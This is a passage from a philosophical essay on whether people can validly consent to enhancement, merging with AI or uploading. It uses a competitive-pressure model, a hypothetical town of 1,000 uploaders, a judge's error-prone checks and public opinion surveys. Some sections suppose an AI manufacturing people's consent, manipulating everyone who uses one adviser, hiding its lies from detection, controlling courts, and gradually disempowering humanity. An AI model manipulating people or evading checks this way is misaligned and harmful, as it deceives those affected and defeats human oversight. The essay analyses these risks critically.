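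Kiener mentions Michael Garnett's distinction between coercion that wrongs a person and a situation so constrained that it is bad for her. Owen could be in such a situation even if no one, including the clinic, was to blame. His self-direction would still have failed, because he no longer controlled whether he changed.

### When each person gains and everyone loses

A small model shows how such a background could develop from free choices. Let x be the share of other people who have enhanced themselves. Staying unchanged is worth 10 − 8x to Owen, and enhancing is worth 12 − 4x. Both values fall as x rises because more enhanced people are competing for the same jobs and flats. The value of staying unchanged falls faster because he can't keep up with them.

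| Others who have enhanced | Owen stays as he is | Owen enhances | His gain from enhancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Half | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Owen does better by enhancing, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 8 instead of the 10 they would have had if nobody had enhanced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

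Owen's gain from enhancing triples from the first row to the last, but the enhancement hasn't improved. If a life worth less than 4 is unlivable, refusing leads to an unlivable life once more than three quarters of the others have enhanced. The first customer went from a good life to a better one, while the last was escaping a life worth 2. Both signed the same form at the same clinic, so a judge can't tell from the paperwork which of them had a livable alternative.

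Owen's signature is also evidence only that he would enhance given what everyone else is doing, not that he wants a world in which everyone enhances. He could sensibly sign the form and still vote to close the clinic.

Other enhancements benefit nearly everyone. When most people learned to read, even those who already could gained from it, but life became harder for anyone who still couldn't read a bus timetable or a contract. So refusal can become unlivable even when a change is good for almost everybody, and a judge has to check for that separately.

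### Losing influence when nobody uses force

The model covers only individual welfare. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. It is mainly about AI systems replacing people, but much of its argument would also apply if merged people replaced unmerged ones.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If machines could do nearly all the work, these systems would no longer need people in these ways. People would also have less power to steer them, because without wages they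 would have less money to spend and less labour to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Nobody has to plan any of this. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials falls behind its rivals. In culture, as more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who don't use it could miss more, until opting out may no longer be workable in some areas. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. They also quote a study of competition between states, which found that under such pressure "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

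Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

This is a problem for the process test even when every customer's consent is sound. Merged people could also lose influence if the AI halves of their minds, or other AIs, made all the decisions that mattered. A thousand people could then each give valid consent and end up in a society that none of them could direct.

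*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a risk that has not materialised. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This matters for Owen because if enhancement stalled when half the population had it, refusing would still be worth 6 to him. People might also notice the process and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is possible, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

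### What keeps refusal real

The simplest way to protect refusers is to give them money. Suppose 85% of people have enhanced, which leaves each refuser with a welfare of 3.2, and that welfare can be transferred like cash. If each enhanced person gives up 0.5, each refuser gains 0.5 × 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.8, and ends up with about 6. Each enhanced person still has 8.1. At this stage, the enhanced each need to give up only a little because there are so few refusers.

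But then the people who refuse depend on what others agree to pay. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can shift a problem instead of solving it. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them, but if they depend on its payments instead, it has power over them.

Legal protection helps most against threats. Some American states have already barred employers from requiring staff to have implanted devices, according to Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022). Such a law stops Owen's boss from ordering him to merge, but she can still hire a merged applicant who works ten times as fast. To protect him from worsening circumstances, the law would have to guarantee him necessities such as a bank account, a doctor who understands his brain, and a court whose rules he can follow.

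Territory would give refusers a place to continue ordinary life, with schools, shops and jobs for people like them. It only works if enough of them live there, since 150 people can't run a hospital. They also have to be able to leave, or the territory begins to resemble the enclosure in which an AI kept two hundred captives.

All these protections depend on political power, because a majority can repeal a payment or sell a valley. If 15% of people refuse, the others can outvote them on everything. The refusers couldn't threaten to strike either, since nobody would need their work. They would be safer with a constitutional veto over a few matters, or with their own farms and power stations. Even property may not protect them for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

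Income support for people who refuse enhancement is cheapest when there are few of them, but that is also when they have the least power to demand it. They should secure legal guarantees while they are still the majority and the people who want to enhance need their agreement.

### A plan to divide humanity

In some hopeful visions of the future, people who refuse transformation live apart from those who accept it, which is meant to protect their choice. Clark summarises one such vision, the essay *A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, in *Import AI 427*, a newsletter about AI research. In that future, a tax on computing power pays for an enormous welfare system. Later, people can merge with machines and leave the planet, upload themselves, or stay on Earth unaugmented. Powerful machine systems watch over everyone.

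The plan does well on two of the four protections. The tax provides an income, and people who refuse get a whole planet. With the merged people gone, those who refused would no longer compete with them for jobs or flats, so the pressure shown in Owen's table would ease.

The essay is less reassuring about political power. The people on Earth would depend on machines that they could not match and presumably could not overrule. If the machines decided in 2150 that Earth's energy was more useful elsewhere, the refusers' legal rights would protect them only as far as the machines were willing to respect those rights. The essay deals with this mainly by assuming that the alignment problem has been solved, so that the machines do what they should.

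The plan also makes people give up more whichever choice they make. Owen might like to merge and keep having lunch with his father, but he can only merge if he leaves the planet. His father can stay on Earth but loses his son. A law that let merged and unmerged people share a city would avoid this, but it would bring back the competition.

Those who chose to change would still need a way to refuse the next change. Kulveit and colleagues describe the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of uploads too fast for anyone else to compete in. Competition in that economy favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Someone who freely uploaded into it could find a year later that she had to speed up, be copied or stop running. A judge should therefore consider people's later choices as well as whether they first chose to leave Earth for a computer.

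### One thousand people

Suppose most of a town's 1,000 people uploaded over a period of forty years. Nobody made copies, so there is still one mind, or one program, for each original person. Suppose also that a perfectly informed judge has sorted them into groups.

| What happened | People | Biological definition | Process test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded with sound consent | 560 | Not human | Pass |
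| Uploaded after manufactured consent | 120 | Not human | Fail |
| Uploaded because refusing had become unlivable | 90 | Not human | Fail |
| Uploaded by proxy decision | 80 | Not human | Depends on the proxy rule |
| Unchanged | 150 | Human | Pass |

There are 150 survivors under a biological definition like the one on Metaculus. Under the process test, 710 people pass, 210 fail, and 80 can't be classified until someone decides when a proxy may choose for another person.

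How many people survived depends on whether uploading preserves a person's mind, so the 710 who passed the test can't be taken as a count of survivors. If uploading does preserve the mind, all 1,000 people are alive, including the 210 who failed, but if it preserves nobody, only the unchanged people are alive.

The 150 may also have passed too easily, because the process test applies only to changes and they haven't changed. Some of them may have wanted to upload and been unable to afford it, or an AI may have talked them out of it. In those cases, staying the same would be no more self-directed than the 120 uploads an AI arranged.

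The groups also affected one another. Suppose life in the town follows Owen's table, with uploading as the enhancement, and the 90 held out until everyone else who was going to upload had done so. By then 760 people had uploaded, and refusing was worth 10 − 8 × 0.76, or 3.92, just below the livable level of 4. Without the 120 manufactured uploads, only 640 would have uploaded by then and refusing would have been worth 4.88, so the 90 might have stayed as they were.

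So whoever manufactured the 120 may be responsible for 210 failures. If an AI did it to make refusal unlivable, it resembles the employer who prevents anyone from building boats. The 560 added even more to the pressure, but they were only making their own choices, and most people would hesitate to blame them.

### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

A real judge can't see who is in which group. She would see 680 people who uploaded voluntarily, as far as anyone could tell, and would have to use imperfect checks for manufactured consent. The checks can miss some of the 120 and wrongly flag some of the 560. The number who appear to pass is

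150 + 560 × (1 − share wrongly flagged) + 120 × (1 − share caught)

In the table below, the 80 proxy cases are still undecided, and the judge correctly identifies the 90 who had no livable alternative.

| Manufactured consent caught | Sound consent wrongly flagged | Appear to pass | Appear to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 710 | 210 |
| 50% | 0% | 770 | 150 |
| 0% | 0% | 830 | 90 |
| 90% | 10% | 666 | 254 |
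| 82% | 18% | 631 | 289 |
| 90% | 30% | 554 | 366 |

A check that misses manufactured consent makes the town look better than it is. Wrongly flagging sound consent makes the town look worse, and can easily change the total more, because far more of the consents are sound. The fifth row uses the balanced accuracy from one set of tests for catching AI lies, and assumes the same error rate for sound and manufactured consent. About half of the 199 people that check would flag would have consented soundly.

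The judge can do better on the total than on individuals. If she knows that her check catches 82% of manufactured consents and wrongly flags 18% of sound ones, she can work backwards from the 199 flags:

(199 − 0.18 × 680) ÷ (0.82 − 0.18) ≈ 120

She still wouldn't know which 120 people they were. A historian of the town may not need to know, but someone who wants to apologise to them would.

This correction works only if she is right about her error rates. She would have measured them on cases where someone knew the answer, and an AI that was really manufacturing consent might be better at hiding it. If her check caught only 40% of the real cases, it would flag about 149 people, and with the same calculation she would estimate 41 manufactured consents instead of 120.

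The totals also don't show how much the errors have in common. Suppose all 680 used the same AI adviser, and the judge thinks there is about an 18% chance that it manipulated all of them and otherwise manipulated none. The expected number of manufactured consents is still 120, but the town has an 82% chance of 830 passes and an 18% chance of only 150. If the residents had used many independent advisers, it would be much less likely that so many of their consents were manufactured.

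### How many failures make a catastrophe

If people worldwide failed the test at the town's rate of 21%, that would be about 1.7 billion people. This would be a terrible wrong, but it is less clear whether it would also be the catastrophe for humanity that the developers told their AI to prevent.

Officials could call the outcome a catastrophe if more than, say, a quarter of people fail. With perfect information, 210 people fail and the town stays under that threshold. If the proxy rule rejects all 80 of the people it covers, the total rises to 290 and the town goes over. The town also goes over if the judge uses the 82% check without correcting for its errors, even if every proxy decision was fine. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and the idea of consent gives no reason to prefer a quarter to a tenth or a half.

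A threshold also doesn't account for which people failed. If the 210 who failed were spread through the town, their families and languages might carry on much as before, but if they were the last speakers of a language, a whole way of life could have ended without anyone's agreement.

It also matters whether the wrong can still be put right. If the 120 can learn what happened to them, sue the company, and refuse the next change, the town has suffered an injustice and begun to deal with it. If the AI has made them content with what was done to them and controls the courts, even 50 cases would be alarming, because nobody could prevent more.

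Kulveit and colleagues would look at power, because they see the catastrophe as people permanently losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. A town could reach that point even if everyone in it passed the test. So a count of failures is best used as a warning. The judge can conclude from a large count that something has gone badly wrong, but she shouldn't be reassured by a small one unless the people who passed can still change where their society is going.

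### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

The 560 people who consented soundly are a majority of the town, but they can't consent on behalf of the others. If 560 people vote to let a surgeon remove another person's kidney, the surgeon still needs that person's permission.

Majorities do decide many things that individuals never agreed to, such as taxes and speed limits. These decisions concern what people share, including the circumstances in which everyone makes their choices. The town could reasonably vote on how much to pay refusers, or whether to keep a hospital for biological patients. In Owen's table, everyone prefers a town where nobody enhances to one where everybody does, so they might even unanimously agree to ban enhancement.

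Ruth would die under a ban on enhancement. The ban would also be hard to maintain if the next town allowed enhancement and grew richer. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar difficulty with limits on AI, since countries that adopt them may lose out to those that don't. An exception for dying people would cover Ruth, and slowing enhancement might win more agreement than banning it.

Votes can be manipulated in the same way as signatures. Suppose the town requires a two-thirds majority to close its last biological hospital, and the 80 people with proxies can't vote, so 614 of the other 920 must vote in favour. The motion fails if only the 560 vote for closure, but it passes with 680 votes if the 120 whose consent an AI manufactured join them. The 150 then lose their hospital because of a decision the town would not have made without the AI's manipulation.

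### What people say about merging now

Most people today wouldn't choose anything like this. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about brain chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately, 78% said they wouldn't want one and 20% said they would. Asked about widespread use, 56% thought it would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. Six in ten expected that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if they became common. The sample was 10,260 adults, according to Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*.

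That headline overstates one of the findings. Pew reported that 59% would find widespread use more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, but people can find something more acceptable without wanting it in their own heads. The finding does suggest that many people care about keeping control after the operation, which the process test requires.

In a more recent survey, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, had 589 Americans rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Physically merging with AI to enhance one's cognitive abilities averaged 2.70. Merging with it to regain physical abilities lost through injury or illness averaged 4.36, slightly above neutral. Participants were also more likely to see a benefit in merging to regain abilities (63%) than in merging to enhance them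 (28%). Each person rated only 12 of the 50 items, so each average is based on ratings from roughly 70 people.

Opinion about uploading was more evenly divided in Dubai. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,001 residents between December 2024 and February 2025 for *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement*. Of these, 34.9% were in favour of transferring their consciousness to an avatar to achieve immortality, 35.2% were against and 30.0% were neutral. It was the least popular of 16 proposals, but support was still high for something that nobody can currently do. The participants belonged to a paid survey panel and 85% had a positive view of robots, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

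People answered these surveys without being told what merger would cost or whether they would survive uploading, so their answers are a poor guide to what anyone would do at a clinic. They are more useful as a record of where opinion started. If one American in five wants a brain chip now and 85% of people have uploaded forty years later, a judge should ask what changed. The cause may be innocent, such as growing familiarity or technology that turned out well. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI tended to find it more acceptable, although people may also seek out the uses they already accept. But if opinion moved mainly after employers began to prefer uploads, or after everyone started using the same adviser, the judge should re-examine the town's 560 sound consents.

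The surveys also show that people who want to merge are currently the minority, so a majority could overrule them. The usual worry is about the people who refuse. A rule that lets the majority decide for everyone would stop those who want to merge now and might force the refusers to merge later, so both groups have a reason to reject it.

### What those who refuse may demand

The 150 can demand that nobody upload them by force or trickery. They can also reasonably demand a decent life as they are, with food, medicine, and laws they can understand. If the figures in Owen's table are roughly right, this would require little from the others.

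It is harder to say whether they can demand that other people stop uploading. Each upload makes their lives a little worse, but so does each new competitor in any trade, and a baker can't usually forbid someone to open a better bakery across the road. They certainly can't require Ruth to die to keep their wages up. Their claim is stronger against steps that would make refusal impossible for everyone, such as shutting down the last farms that grow food for biological bodies. It seems fair to let them veto those few steps, but a veto over everything would let 150 people demand concessions from the other 850 in return for consent.

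People who refuse transformation should also be able to change their minds. A woman who refuses at thirty may have a failing heart at eighty, and the clinic shouldn't turn her away because she once said no.

The refusers would owe something similar to their own children. A girl born among the 150 never chose to stay biological, and her parents might prefer that she not hear about uploading. When she grows up, she should be free to leave, and to talk to people who have uploaded before she decides.
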